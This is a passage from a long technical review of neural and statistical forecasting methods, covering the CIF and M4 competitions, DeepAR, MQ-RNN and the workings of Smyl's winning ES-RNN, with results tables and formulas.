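The Computational Intelligence in Forecasting competition (CIF) was open to neural networks, fuzzy systems and related methods. The invitation from Štěpnička and Burda, *Computational Intelligence in Forecasting (CIF)*, made average sMAPE the only criterion. The 72 monthly series had at most 108 values each, and 24 of the series were real indicators of bank risk while 48 were artificial. Contestants had to forecast twelve months of 57 series and six months of the other 15. Smyl (2016), in *Cognitive Toolkit Helps Win 2016 CIF International Time Series Competition*, reports that 16 participants made 19 submissions, eight of them based on neural networks.

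Smyl took logarithms, removed the seasonality with STL and used a single LSTM layer followed by a linear layer. For series with a twelve-month horizon, the network read fifteen months and forecast all twelve at once. Forecasting one month at a time and feeding each result back in had made the forecasts unstable. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Smyl trained one global model for each of the two horizons, so the larger training set had only 57 series. Training took a few minutes on a PC with one graphics processor.

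Bandara and colleagues later reported the full results. Bagged ETS, one of the other submissions, fits exponential smoothing to many resampled versions of a series and averages the forecasts.

| Method | Mean sMAPE (%) | Median sMAPE (%) | Mean MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry ("LSTMs and ETS") | 10.83 | 6.60 | 0.79 |
| ETS | 11.87 | 6.67 | 0.84 |
| Bagged ETS | 13.13 | 5.98 | 0.83 |
| Another entry ("LSTM") | 13.33 | 8.20 | 0.95 |
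| ARIMA | 14.56 | 7.03 | 0.92 |
| Theta | 14.76 | 11.01 | 1.25 |
| Seasonal naïve | 19.05 | 12.72 | 1.29 |

The label "LSTMs and ETS" suggests that exponential smoothing contributed to the winning forecasts, though Smyl's own account mentions only the LSTM. Any contribution was probably small, since a single LSTM that Bandara and colleagues trained on all 72 series after the competition had a mean sMAPE of 10.69% without exponential smoothing.

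The benchmarks were strong, and the winner clearly beat ETS on the official measure. But I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from the size of the gap, including when choosing software for a retailer.

There are only 72 series, so a single series on which ETS did 75 percentage points worse would account for the whole difference in average error. The two methods have almost the same median error, and Bagged ETS has the lowest median of all. Bagged ETS and the winning entry had almost the same average rank, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

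The best statistical method came only sixth on the real series, but a statistical method, Bagged ETS, won on the artificial ones. Smyl guesses that this is because statistical methods usually assume Gaussian noise, while real series have more outliers. Bandara and colleagues suggest instead that a network may learn nothing useful about one artificial series from the others. Both explanations fit the results, and 24 real series are too few to decide between them.

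Bandara and colleagues also trained a single LSTM on the 111 cash machine series from the older NN5 competition, where it was less accurate than exponential smoothing (ETS). Its mean sMAPE was 23.46%, against 21.46% for ETS and 25.29% for ARIMA, and the difference from ETS was statistically significant. Grouping similar series before training reduced the LSTM's error, but it remained higher than that of ETS.

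### Suilin's network for Wikipedia traffic

In 2017 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, held one on forecasting the daily views of about 145,000 Wikipedia pages roughly two months ahead. The error measure was again sMAPE. Suilin won with a recurrent network trained on all the pages.

Suilin started from the idea that a page's future views depend on its yearly and quarterly seasonality and its recent trend. The network has an encoder, which reads the page's past views, and a decoder, which forecasts one day at a time, using each prediction as an input for the next day. Both use gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Since a recurrent state tends to lose information over hundreds of steps, Suilin also supplied the views from a quarter and a year earlier at every step, which gave the network direct access to the seasonal pattern without a separate procedure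 to remove it.

Suilin otherwise did little to prepare the data beyond taking logarithms, scaling each page's views separately and adding a few features such as the page's language and the day of the week. Suilin's code, published as *Kaggle Web Traffic Time Series Forecasting* (Arturus, 2017), trains three copies of the network from different random starting weights and saves each one ten times near the end of training. It then averages the forecasts from all 30 versions to make the result less dependent on chance.

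The contest showed that a global recurrent network could forecast a very large and varied collection of series and beat many skilled competitors. It is weaker evidence of how such networks compare with statistical methods, because Kaggle ranked entrants against one another and not against ETS or ARIMA fitted to the same pages.

### DeepAR

Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), all at Amazon, designed a global recurrent network in *DeepAR* that forecasts a whole probability distribution for each series. A retailer can use the distribution to decide how much stock to order. If running out is costly, it may want enough to cover demand nine times out of ten, which it can't work out from the most likely sales figure alone.

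At each step the network takes the previous value of the series, $y_{i,t-1}$, along with other information $x_{i,t}$, such as the week of the year and the age of the product, and updates its state:

$$h_{i,t} = \text{LSTM}(h_{i,t-1},\; y_{i,t-1},\; x_{i,t})$$

It then computes the parameters of a distribution for $y_{i,t}$ from the state. For data such as electricity use, the distribution is Gaussian and the parameters are its mean and standard deviation. Sales are whole numbers, often zero and sometimes very large, so Salinas and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution for them. It has a mean $\mu$ and a shape parameter $\alpha$, and its variance is $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$. With a mean of 10 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the variance is 60. A Poisson distribution, the simplest choice for counts, would have a variance of only 10 and would give large orders far too low a probability.

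Training maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to what actually happened:

$$\sum_i \sum_t \log p\big(y_{i,t} \mid \mu_{i,t}, \alpha_{i,t}\big)$$

The network loses points for a distribution centred on the wrong value and also for one that is too narrow or too wide.

#### Scaling and sampling

Amazon's products sell at extremely different rates, with a great many slow sellers and a few very fast ones. DeepAR handles this by giving each series a scale equal to 1 plus its average past value,

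$$\nu_i = 1 + \frac{1}{t_0}\sum_{t=1}^{t_0} y_{i,t}$$

where $t_0$ is the number of past values in the window. It divides the inputs by $\nu_i$ and multiplies the predicted mean by $\nu_i$ at the end. For the negative binomial, it also divides the shape parameter by $\sqrt{\nu_i}$. The 1 prevents division by zero for products that have not sold anything.

Even with scaling, training may include too few examples of fast-selling products for the network to learn to forecast them well. Suppose 990 products sell one unit a week and ten sell 999. If training picks products at random with equal probability, only 1% of the examples come from the fast sellers. DeepAR instead picks each series with a probability proportional to its scale, $\nu_i$. The slow sellers have a scale of 2 and the fast ones a scale of 1,000, so about 83% of the examples come from the ten fast sellers.

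Sampling fast-selling products more often suits a company that cares about its total forecast error in units. Salinas and colleagues also scored their forecasts by adding up the losses over all products and dividing by total sales, which likewise gives fast sellers more weight. There would be less reason to sample this way in a competition that weights every series equally, as CIF did.

#### Forecasting by sampled paths

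During training, the network receives the true previous value at each step. When it forecasts, later values are unknown, so it draws a random value from its predicted distribution for the first week, uses that value as the input for the second week, and repeats this to the end of the horizon. The result is one possible future, or sample path. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths per series. To cover demand in a given week nine times out of ten, the retailer would sort that week's 200 values from lowest to highest and order about as many units as the 180th.

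The paths also show how demand in one week relates to demand in the next, which matters if an order has to last several weeks. The retailer can add up the demand in each path over those weeks and sort the totals. Salinas and colleagues tested the importance of this relation by shuffling each week's values among the paths. This left the distribution for each week unchanged, but the forecasts of total sales over nine weeks became less reliable, and their loss at the 90% level rose by 10%.

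For new products, DeepAR can start a training window before the first sale and fill the missing weeks or months with zeros. This gives the network many examples of product launches, from which it learns how sales usually develop. The network also receives an embedding that represents a broad product category in the retail data and the individual series in the smaller datasets.

#### Results and baselines

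Salinas and colleagues tested DeepAR on five datasets.

| Data | Number of series | Interval | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts sold by a US company | 1,046 | Monthly | Statistical methods |
| Amazon sales, smaller set | 39,700 | Weekly | Statistical methods |
| Amazon sales, larger set | 534,884 | Weekly | Statistical methods |
| Electricity use by customer | 370 | Hourly | Matrix factorisation |
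| Traffic on San Francisco roads | 963 | Hourly | Matrix factorisation |

The DeepAR paper reports that the method improved accuracy by around 15% over the best existing methods. On the electricity data, the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of actual values was 0.07 for DeepAR, compared with 0.16 for matrix factorisation, which describes all the series as mixtures of a few shared ones. On the traffic data, it was 0.17 for DeepAR and 0.20 for matrix factorisation. Training and forecasting on the largest dataset, which had more than half a million series, took less than ten hours on one machine with a single graphics processor.

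The DeepAR paper also tested simpler versions of the network. A version with a Gaussian output distribution was much less accurate on sales than one with the negative binomial. A version with the negative binomial but without the scaling and weighted sampling was less accurate than DeepAR on the Amazon data, but about as accurate on the car parts, whose sales differ much less in size. Every version was a global recurrent network, so the differences in accuracy must come from the output distribution and the treatment of scale.

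The statistical baselines for the sales data were reasonable but not the strongest available. They included ETS, Croston's method (a form of exponential smoothing for products that often sell nothing), and two models designed for sales counts. The last three suited the data better than plain ETS. Salinas and colleagues used only the additive ETS models, because the multiplicative ones ran into numerical problems on some series. They did not test ARIMA, Theta or an average of several methods, and their electricity and traffic comparisons included no exponential smoothing. They also did not test a simple pooled regression, so it is unclear how much of the 15% gain came from recurrence and how much from learning across series.

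*DeepAR* nonetheless became a standard method. The documentation of PyTorch Forecasting's *deepar* describes it as one of the most popular forecasting algorithms and a frequent baseline, and *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (2022) describes a system that uses it to predict staff attendance for labour planning. Some later tests were less favourable. *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (2020) compared DeepAR and two other probabilistic models with simple methods on sales data, and found that linear regression and an ordinary feed-forward network had lower root mean squared errors. Root mean squared error assesses only a single forecast value, not the distribution that DeepAR is mainly meant to predict, but the result still casts doubt on any general claim that the recurrent network is more accurate.

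### MQ-RNN and the build-up of errors

DeepAR's forecast for week 52 depends on 51 earlier values that the network generated, so a small error in its one-step forecast can grow. If a model overestimates growth by 1% a week, its forecast is about 13% too high after twelve weeks and 68% too high after a year. The network has also trained only on true past values, and may do badly when its inputs are its own forecasts.

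Wen, Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon avoided this in *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster* (2017) by forecasting every horizon directly, as Smyl had done in the CIF competition. The forecast for week 52, for example, does not use the forecast for week 51 as an input. Their network, MQ-RNN, processes a product's history with an LSTM. A feed-forward network then turns the LSTM's final state, together with known future events such as promotions, into a summary for each coming week. A smaller network converts each summary into the required quantiles for that week.

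A quantile is the value that demand should stay below with a given probability $q$. MQ-RNN learns it directly, without assuming a particular distribution, by minimising the quantile loss

$$L_q(y, \hat y) = q\,\max(0,\, y - \hat y) + (1-q)\,\max(0,\, \hat y - y)$$

For $q = 0.9$, a forecast of 20 gives a loss of 4.5 if demand is 25, but only 0.5 if it is 15. Because a forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, the average loss is smallest when demand exceeds the forecast one time in ten. However, MQ-RNN gives separate quantiles for each week and no paths, so the retailer cannot add up the quantiles to find the distribution of total demand over several weeks.

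Wen and colleagues also made training more efficient by having MQ-RNN process each series once and make a full set of forecasts at every step, so that one pass provides errors from all possible forecast origins. DeepAR instead cuts a series into many windows and treats each as a separate example. Wen and colleagues found that their approach made training more stable and the forecasts more accurate.

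The main test of MQ-RNN used weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products. The model was trained on data from before 2016 and made forecasts from each week of 2016, up to a year ahead. It did better than versions with different main components. One version assumed a particular distribution instead of learning quantiles, and its 80% intervals were on average almost twice as wide as MQ-RNN's.

Wen and colleagues expected errors to build up in a recursive network, which feeds its own predictions back in. But when they compared one with MQ-RNN, the recursive network had no particular disadvantage at long horizons, although its forecasts were usually flat. Salinas and colleagues had likewise noticed no harm from training DeepAR on true values and forecasting from sampled ones, and a training method meant to prevent such harm brought no clear improvement. Errors can accumulate in theory, and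 Smyl saw instability in practice, but on Amazon's data the problem seems to have been small.

Wen and colleagues' most accurate version replaced the LSTM with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all along the series. They caution that this version differed from the others in more than one setting. Even so, the result was an early sign that a global network might not need recurrence. *Impact of HPO on AutoML Forecasting Ensembles* (2023) uses this convolutional version, MQ-CNN, rather than the recurrent one.

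The Amazon test compared only neural networks, so it does not show how they perform against exponential smoothing or ARIMA. Wen and colleagues did compare MQ-RNN with outside competitors, using data from a 2014 energy forecasting competition. Its average quantile loss was 2.63 for electricity prices, against 2.72 for the winner, and 7.43 for electricity load, against 7.45. They obtained these scores after the competition was over, and the second margin is tiny. Each task was to forecast a single series with several years of hourly data, so the network was local in these tests. Its success shows that a recurrent network can do well on a single series if it is long enough.

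### Smyl's tests on the M3 data

Of the studies in these years, Smyl's own experiments tested recurrent networks against the strongest statistical methods. In *Ensemble of Specialized Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Smyl (2017) trained LSTMs across the 1,428 monthly series of M3 and compared them with a wide range of methods. In one version, Smyl trained seven networks with the same design, each mainly on the series it forecast best, and combined their forecasts.

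| Method | sMAPE (%) |
|---|---|
| Bagged ETS | 13.64 |
| Smyl's own smoothing model (SGT) | 13.72 |
| Theta | 13.89 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 13.91 |
| Specialised LSTMs | 13.99 |
| ETS | 14.15 |
| Ordinary LSTMs, combined | 14.35 |
| ARIMA | 14.98 |

The specialised networks were more accurate than either ETS or ARIMA alone, but not more accurate than the plain average of their forecasts, which anyone could compute with standard software. Even this result slightly overstates the networks' accuracy, because Smyl stopped their training when the error on the last 18 months began to rise, and then scored them on the same 18 months.

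Smyl had also tried LSTMs on the 645 yearly series of M3, which have between 14 and 40 values. With minimal preparation of the data, an LSTM trained across all the series had an sMAPE of 16.4%, compared with 17.37% for ETS, 17.12% for ARIMA and 18.57% for the neural network that had entered M3. Pooling had made the LSTM competitive on series far too short to train a network on individually. Using ETS to prepare the data reduced the LSTM's error to 15.94%, and using LGT, a more flexible smoothing model that Smyl had designed, reduced it to 15.46%. But LGT alone, fitted to one series at a time, had the lowest error, at 15.23%.

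## The M4 competition of 2018: design and results

Smyl had tested recurrent networks on the M3 series, whose final values had been public for years. Makridakis and Petropoulos complain that by then forecasters were choosing settings that happened to do well on those known values. The M4 competition avoided this problem because only the organisers had the values that entrants were trying to forecast. It had 100,000 series, 33 times as many as M3.

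The contest ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, and the organisers released the missing values on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Prizes totalled €27,000, including €9,000 for the most accurate method and €5,000 for the best prediction intervals. The University of Nicosia announced that year that 50 of the 248 participants had forecast every series. The competition's code repository, *M4 methods*, reports 49 valid entries. Ten benchmarks and two further standards of comparison brought the total to 61 methods.

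### The series and their missing dates

The organisers drew the series at random from a database of 900,000, according to *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020). The series came in six frequencies, and *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists the shortest and longest histories in each.

| Frequency | Series | Steps to forecast | Shortest history | Longest history |
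|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | 835 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | 866 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | 2,794 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 | 2,597 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 | 9,919 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 | 960 |

A full entry contained about 1.28 million forecasts. Every series had the same weight in the average errors, so the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which made up 95% of all series, largely determined the ranking. Even very poor forecasts for the 414 hourly series would have had little effect on an entrant's overall score.

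The series also fell into six domains. *M4 Competition* (2018), a notice from the organisers' Institute For the Future in Nicosia, lists 25,121 microeconomic series, 24,534 financial, 19,402 macroeconomic, 18,798 from industry, 8,708 demographic and 3,437 others. All the hourly series were in the last group.

Entrants knew the frequency and domain of each series but not what it measured or when it started, so they could not use knowledge of an industry or allow for a recession. They also could not label the December observations for a recurrent network, so it could not learn a December peak shared across series. Even the frequencies were vague, since a "daily" series might have five days a week or seven, as Castle and colleagues point out.

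The missing dates caused another problem for anyone who trained one model on many series. Suppose one record of car sales ends in 2012 and a similar one ends in 2016. The second covers the years that entrants must forecast for the first, so a model trained on both may learn from information that no forecaster would have had in 2012. Castle and colleagues warn that methods trained on the whole database can use future data in this way without anyone intending it.

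### The benchmarks

Nine of the twelve benchmarks and standards were single statistical methods: three naïve forecasts, three forms of exponential smoothing (simple, Holt and damped), Theta, ETS and ARIMA. The others were Comb and two small neural networks.

Naïve2 set the scale for the scores. It begins with a test for seasonality, which compares the correlation between values one full season apart, $r_S$, with the correlations at shorter gaps:

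$$R = \frac{T\,r_S^2}{1 + 2\,(r_1^2 + \dots + r_{S-1}^2)}$$

The method treats a series as seasonal if $R$ is above about 2.71, the 10% threshold. For example, a series might have 36 months of data, a correlation of 0.5 at twelve months, and squared correlations at the shorter gaps that add up to 1. Its $R$ is then $36 \times 0.25 / 3 = 3$, so it counts as seasonal.

Naïve2 then divides each value by a factor for its season, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies it by the factor for each coming season. If a product sold 150 units in December, and the factors are 1.5 for December and 0.8 for January, the adjusted value is 100 and the January forecast is 80. If a series fails the test, Naïve2 gives the plain naïve forecast.

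The test detects seasonality too often. It assumes that neighbouring values are not strongly correlated, but most M4 series change slowly and their values are highly correlated at every lag. When Castle and colleagues applied the test to growth rates instead, it detected seasonality in fewer series.

Comb averages the forecasts of simple, Holt and damped smoothing, after the same seasonal adjustment. With a level of 100, a slope of 2 units a month and a damping factor of 0.9, the three methods forecast 100, 124 and 112.9 for a year ahead, which Comb averages to 112.3. Comb was the benchmark the organisers expected a good entry to beat.

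The two networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is an ordinary feed-forward network, and a simple recurrent network (RNN). The organisers trained a separate copy of each network on each series, so both were local models, like the networks that had done badly on the M3 data.

The organisers wrote the statistical benchmarks in R and the networks in Python. Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, found that the two sets of code used inconsistent tests for seasonality.

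### How M4 scored the forecasts

The official score was the overall weighted average, or OWA. The organisers averaged a method's sMAPE over all 100,000 series, did the same with its MASE, divided each average by that of Naïve2, and took the mean of the two ratios:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{A_0} + \frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the method's average sMAPE and average MASE, and $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the same averages for Naïve2. Naïve2 therefore has an OWA of exactly 1, and lower is better. Smyl's winning entry had an average sMAPE of 11.374% and an average MASE of 1.536, against 13.564% and 1.912 for Naïve2. The ratios are 0.839 and 0.803, which average to an OWA of 0.821.

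Although each series counted once, some kinds of series influenced the score more than others. The winner's MASE was 2.98 on yearly data and 0.88 on monthly data, according to *FFORMPP* (2019), a paper on choosing forecasting methods automatically. Yearly series were 23% of the collection but contributed about 45% of the winner's average MASE. Zeros could not distort sMAPE, however, because every value in M4 was positive.

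M4 was the first M competition to score prediction intervals as well. Entrants could submit a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ for each forecast, meant to contain the actual value 95% of the time. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an actual value $Y$ it is

$$\frac{1}{q}\Big[(U - L) + 40\,\max(0,\, L - Y) + 40\,\max(0,\, Y - U)\Big]$$

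averaged over the horizon and over all series, where $q$ is the denominator of MASE. Take an interval from 90 to 130 on a series with $q = 11$. If sales turn out to be 120, the score is 40/11, or about 3.6. If they are 140, the penalty adds 400 and the score rises to 40. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, and with that factor a forecaster does best on average by giving the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

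### The overall ranking

Makridakis and colleagues published the full results in 2020. The main official scores are these:

| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl, ES-RNN (1st) | 11.37 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and co-authors, FFORMA (2nd) | 11.72 | 1.551 | 0.838 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri (8th, best single statistical method) | 11.99 | 1.601 | 0.861 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
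| Comb | 12.55 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| ARIMA | 12.67 | 1.666 | 0.903 |
| ETS | 12.73 | 1.680 | 0.908 |
| Naïve2 | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |
| RNN benchmark | 21.15 | 2.685 | 1.482 |
| MLP benchmark | 21.65 | 3.225 | 1.642 |

The winner fits exponential smoothing to each series together with a recurrent network that many series share. Its sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's and 16.1% lower than Naïve2's, and its OWA was 8.6% lower than Comb's. Makridakis and Petropoulos give the improvement over Naïve2 as 19.3% because they divide the difference in sMAPE by the winner's score instead of Naïve2's.

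The runner-up, FFORMA, averages the forecasts of several standard methods, with weights that a machine learning model learned from many series. Its OWA was 6.7% below Comb's. The next four entries, all combinations of statistical methods, had OWAs 5.6% to 6.3% below Comb's.

A recurrent network thus contributed to the most accurate forecasts, while another had an error nearly 50% higher than that of a seasonal naïve rule. However, the bottom two rows of the table probably understate how accurate neural networks can be. When Löning and Király reran both benchmarks with newer software, the recurrent network's OWA fell to 1.067 and the MLP's to 1.156. On daily series, the MLP's sMAPE dropped by 62%. Löning and Király suspect that the software libraries had improved. On MASE alone, the new recurrent network was about level with Naïve2, at 1.902 against 1.912. It was still far less accurate than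 Theta.

The organisers' first paper, from 2018, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. That count alone doesn't show that combining improved accuracy, because combining was also the most popular approach among entrants when the organisers counted in February. The sixth-placed entry provides better evidence because its components can be scored separately. *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) describes this entry, which took the median of four forecasts, from ETS, ARIMA, a version of Theta and a less common smoothing model. ETS alone had an sMAPE 7.1% higher than the median, ARIMA 6.7% higher and the Theta version 2.6% higher. With four models, the median discards the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the other two, so one very inaccurate forecast has little effect.

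That entry was 5.6% better than Comb on OWA, about two thirds of the winner's gain. It fitted every model to one series at a time and used no machine learning.

The best single statistical method, by Legaki and Koutsouri, was Theta with one change. After removing seasonality they applied a Box-Cox transformation,

$$y(\lambda) = \frac{y^{\lambda} - 1}{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the shape of the series alone and 0 means taking logarithms. Castle and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for the M4 data and found that most values were close to one end or the other. In logarithms, a straight trend line is steady percentage growth, which suits many economic series better than adding the same amount each year. This change alone took Theta from 0.897 to 0.861.

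Six entries used only machine learning. Makridakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that none was as accurate as Comb, and that only one, a convolutional network by Trotta, was more accurate than Naïve2. According to Löning and Király, many of the machine learning entries needed several series for training. If so, local training cannot fully explain the failure of these six, and training across series was not enough to produce a good entry.

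Smyl and the FFORMA team also submitted the two best sets of prediction intervals, each of which contained close to 95% of the actual values. The organisers called this an "amazing success", since intervals from standard methods are usually too narrow. Doornik, Castle and Hendry came third with a score of 15.18, even though they had aimed for 90% coverage. They later widened their intervals to allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters and improved the score to about 13.1, though by then they knew the results.

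### Differences between frequencies

Löning and Király give OWA scores for each frequency. For Comb and for Legaki and Koutsouri's method, they report scores from their own re-runs, which differ slightly from the official scores.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.851 | 1.046 | 0.440 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.796 | 1.019 | 0.484 |
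| Legaki and Koutsouri (re-run) | 0.776 | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 1.009 |
| Comb (re-run) | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.982 | 1.506 |
| Trotta, best pure machine learning | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.996 | 1.071 | 0.634 |

Smyl's method won on the yearly and monthly series and tied with FFORMA, the other leading method, on the quarterly series. FFORMA did better on the weekly and daily series, but there were fewer than 4,600 of those in total.

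On yearly data, Legaki and Koutsouri's modified Theta method was about as accurate as the winner. This is a little surprising, because yearly series are often short, and short series should gain most from a model trained on many series. On monthly data the winner was much more accurate, with an error score of 0.836 against 0.904.

Hardly anyone beat the naïve forecast on daily data, and the competition's winner did worse than the naïve forecast. Castle and colleagues had expected this because the daily series are largely financial, and prices behave much like random walks. The third-placed team, Pawlikowski and co-authors, was an exception, with a MASE of 2.64 on daily series, compared with 3.45 for the winner and 3.33 for Theta. Another team, from the University of Tartu, came second on daily data partly by noticing that some of the series were highly correlated. When correlated series end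 on different dates, the one that ends later can be used to predict the other's future values, so a good score on M4's daily data is weak evidence of skill at forecasting daily data in general.

The hourly results were the most uneven. Comb did 50% worse than Naïve2 because of one of its three components, Holt's method, which extends the latest slope in a straight line for 48 hours. *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods* (Sekitani and Murakami, 2022) reports an sMAPE of 29.2% for Holt's method on hourly data, against 18.1% for simple smoothing. Doornik, Castle and Hendry took first place on the hourly data by averaging an autoregression with a damped estimate of growth and then fitting a second, richer model to the result.

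Machine learning did well on the hourly series even without pooling. Löning and Király trained a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) on each series and got an OWA of 0.493. The difference from the winner's 0.440 was not statistically significant. Each hourly series had at least 700 observations and a strong daily cycle, which was enough data to fit a flexible local model. Across all of M4, the same method was barely better than Naïve2.

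### Significance and computing time

The organisers compared the methods using a test called multiple comparisons with the best. It ranks all the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks, and treats two methods as different only if their average ranks are far enough apart. As Makridakis and Petropoulos explain, the test found no significant difference among the top five entries, which were Smyl's method and four combinations. One might have expected even small differences to be significant with 100,000 series.

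Ranks ignore the size of an error, which helps explain how a clear lead in OWA can disappear when methods are compared by rank. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) rescored the M4 entries on part of the monthly data. Smyl's method and the third-placed entry had almost the same OWA, 0.848 and 0.849, but Smyl's had the worse average rank, 10.72 against 10.38. A method can have the lowest average error because it avoids a few very large errors, even if it isn't the closest on most series. By contrast, Petropoulos found that the median of the top six entries had significantly better ranks than any single entry but about the same average errors.

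Neither measure is much help in predicting how the ranking would change in another period. M4 tested each series from a single forecast origin, and economic series tend to rise and fall together, so its 100,000 series contain much less information than 100,000 independent ones would. Castle and colleagues moved the origin through the last years of the yearly data and scored a few simple methods at each origin. The methods' ranking changed, and their scores varied about as much as on M3, which had only 645 yearly series. They conclude that success on one sample is not enough. The winner's 2% lead over FFORMA may therefore depend on the choice of period, but its lead of nearly 9% over Comb is harder to attribute to that choice.

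Computing times varied far more than accuracy. Löning and Király list the organisers' original times for all 100,000 series: 3 minutes for Naïve2, 13 minutes for Theta, 33 minutes for Comb, about 50 hours for ARIMA, about 25 hours for the MLP and 45 days for the recurrent network. The recurrent network took about 5,000 times as long as Theta, and its OWA was 65% higher. Most of that time went into training a separate network for each series.

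Petropoulos and Svetunkov report that the sixth-placed combination took about 2 to 4.5 seconds per monthly series on a laptop, depending on the length of the series, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds for ETS. At 3 seconds per series, all of M4 would take three and a half days on one processor. Choosing a method could take much more computing time than running it. One participant told the organisers about a huge electricity bill from running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months.

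### What the organisers expected and what they concluded

The organisers recorded their predictions before they saw the results. They correctly expected combinations to be more accurate than single methods. They also expected most machine learning methods to do no better than statistical ones, with perhaps one or two doing slightly better. They were right about the six pure machine learning entries but underestimated the hybrid that won. They expected prediction intervals to be too narrow, but those of the two best entries were not.

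In 2018 Makridakis and colleagues called the hybrid "the biggest surprise" and stressed that machine learning performed poorly on its own. They advised combining methods and looking for further gains in mixtures of statistics and machine learning.

By 2020 the tone had changed, and Makridakis and Petropoulos wrote that M4 had ended a "forecasting winter" that began with the 1979 study, and that it had proved complex methods much more accurate than simple ones. They noted that sixteen methods beat Comb (the 2018 paper had counted seventeen), six of them by more than 5%. As explanations, they listed first a new generation of full-time forecasters who program well, then advances in machine learning, and then faster computers.

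The results support a narrower claim. The most accurate method was complex, and so was the second, but much of the improvement over Comb was available from simple methods. Besides the median of four standard models, there is a method that Castle and colleagues devised after the competition. It takes logarithms of nearly every series, measures average growth, and continues half of that growth into the future with a small correction for the latest error:

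$$\hat z_{T+h} = z_T + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar g\,h + \theta\,e_T$$

Here $z$ is the logarithm of the series after any seasonal adjustment, $\bar g$ is its average change per period, $e_T$ is the last one-step error and $\theta$ is the only parameter that has to be searched for. If a series has grown by about 4% a year, the method forecasts growth of about 2% a year. Its OWA on M4 was 0.865, which would have put it level with the ninth-placed entry. Castle and colleagues had the advantage of already knowing the M4 data, but a rule this simple leaves little room for overfitting.

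Makridakis and Petropoulos also repeat, with approval, a commentator's view that M4 should be the death knell for ARIMA. The scores do not support this view. ARIMA came within 0.005 of Comb and slightly ahead of ETS, and it was a component of the fifth-, sixth- and seventh-placed entries.

The organisers hoped that other researchers would keep using the M4 series to test new methods. To make this easier, they published the data and code and reproduced the forecasts of nearly half the entries, including the top nine. In the 2026 comparison on monthly data, *Foundation or Formula?* found that four M4 entries, including Smyl's, still outperformed every model it tested that had been pretrained on large collections of other series.

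## The M4 winner: how ES-RNN works

ES-RNN combines smoothing models, which are fitted to one series at a time, with LSTMs trained across many series. Smyl had earlier tested the two kinds of model against each other on the M3 series. Those smoothing models ran in Stan, a statistical modelling language that lets users combine almost any formulas. Smyl then realised that DyNet, a neural network library, allowed much the same freedom, so a single model could contain both smoothing equations and a network.

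The combination was meant to fix a weakness of purely global networks. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, write that networks trained across many series "average their responses too much", so the forecasts are not specific enough to each series. ES-RNN therefore gives each series its own small smoothing model, which tracks the series' level and seasonal pattern. A recurrent network shared by many series forecasts how far each series will move from its current level.

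### From the series to the network's inputs

For a quarterly series, the smoothing part consists of two equations:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

$$s_{t+4} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

The first equation applies simple exponential smoothing to the seasonally adjusted value $y_t/s_t$. The second updates the seasonal factor for the same quarter of the following year. Both come from the Holt-Winters method, the seasonal version of Holt's, which also has an equation for the slope. Smyl removed the slope equation because the network would supply the trend, and the trend would probably not be a straight line.

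Suppose a product's level was 187.5 last quarter. This quarter has a seasonal factor of 0.8, and the product sells 200 units. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the seasonally adjusted sales are $200 / 0.8 = 250$ and the new level is $0.2 \times 250 + 0.8 \times 187.5 = 200$. Sales equal the new level, so their ratio is 1 and next year's factor for this quarter is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$.

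Monthly and weekly series use the same equations with periods of 12 and 52. Yearly series have only a level. Hourly series have two sets of seasonal factors, one for the hours of the day and one for the hours of the week, and the method divides by both. Smyl's text describes the daily model as having no seasonality, but the published settings give it a seven-day cycle.

The network then reads a window of recent values that covers at least one full seasonal cycle. The method divides each value by the latest level in the window and by the value's own seasonal factor, then takes the logarithm:

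$$x_j = \log\frac{y_j}{\ell_t\,s_j}$$

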